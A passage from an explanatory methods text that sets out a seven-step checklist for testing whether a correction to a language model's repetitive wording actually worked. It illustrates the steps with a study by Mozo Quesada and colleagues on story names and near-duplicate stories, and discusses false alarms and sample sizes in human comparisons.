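1. Before making the correction, write down the target, the acceptable range around it and the largest loss of quality worth accepting.
2. Repeat the original measurement on new prompts, with the same sampling settings and the same labelling method. If the correction changed the kind of text the model writes, check the labels by hand again. Report each model, language and genre separately.
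3. Test conditions that the correction didn't cover, such as other system prompts and longer conversations.
4. Measure repetition without a list of forbidden items, for example by the chance that two outputs match. Then count likely substitutes, such as other names or other corrective phrases, and broader features such as plot.
5. Check accuracy on questions with known answers, and have people compare old and new outputs without knowing which is which.
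6. If the correction involved training, give a second copy of the model the same amount of training without the correction. If a phrase falls from 10 uses per 10,000 words to 4 in the corrected model and to 7 in the copy, the correction accounts for only half of the drop.
7. Repeat the check after any later training.

The broader features in the fourth step are easy to neglect. Most of Mozo Quesada and colleagues' prompts contained five pictures that the story had to include. When the researchers left them out, the share of near-duplicate stories rose from 38% to 71%, and the stories resembled one another whichever method was used to choose the names.

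Counting many possible substitutes produces false alarms. Among 100 unrelated patterns, about five will seem to change at the usual 5% significance level even if the correction affected none of them. A second batch of outputs can show which changes are real.

The comparison by human readers needs enough people and texts. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had three readers judge pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced each one. The readers found the names from the strictest method more natural in six of the eight pairs on which they reached a verdict, a result that chance could easily produce. A small comparison can also miss a loss of quality. Detecting a 60/40 preference reliably takes about 200 pairs with a clear verdict.
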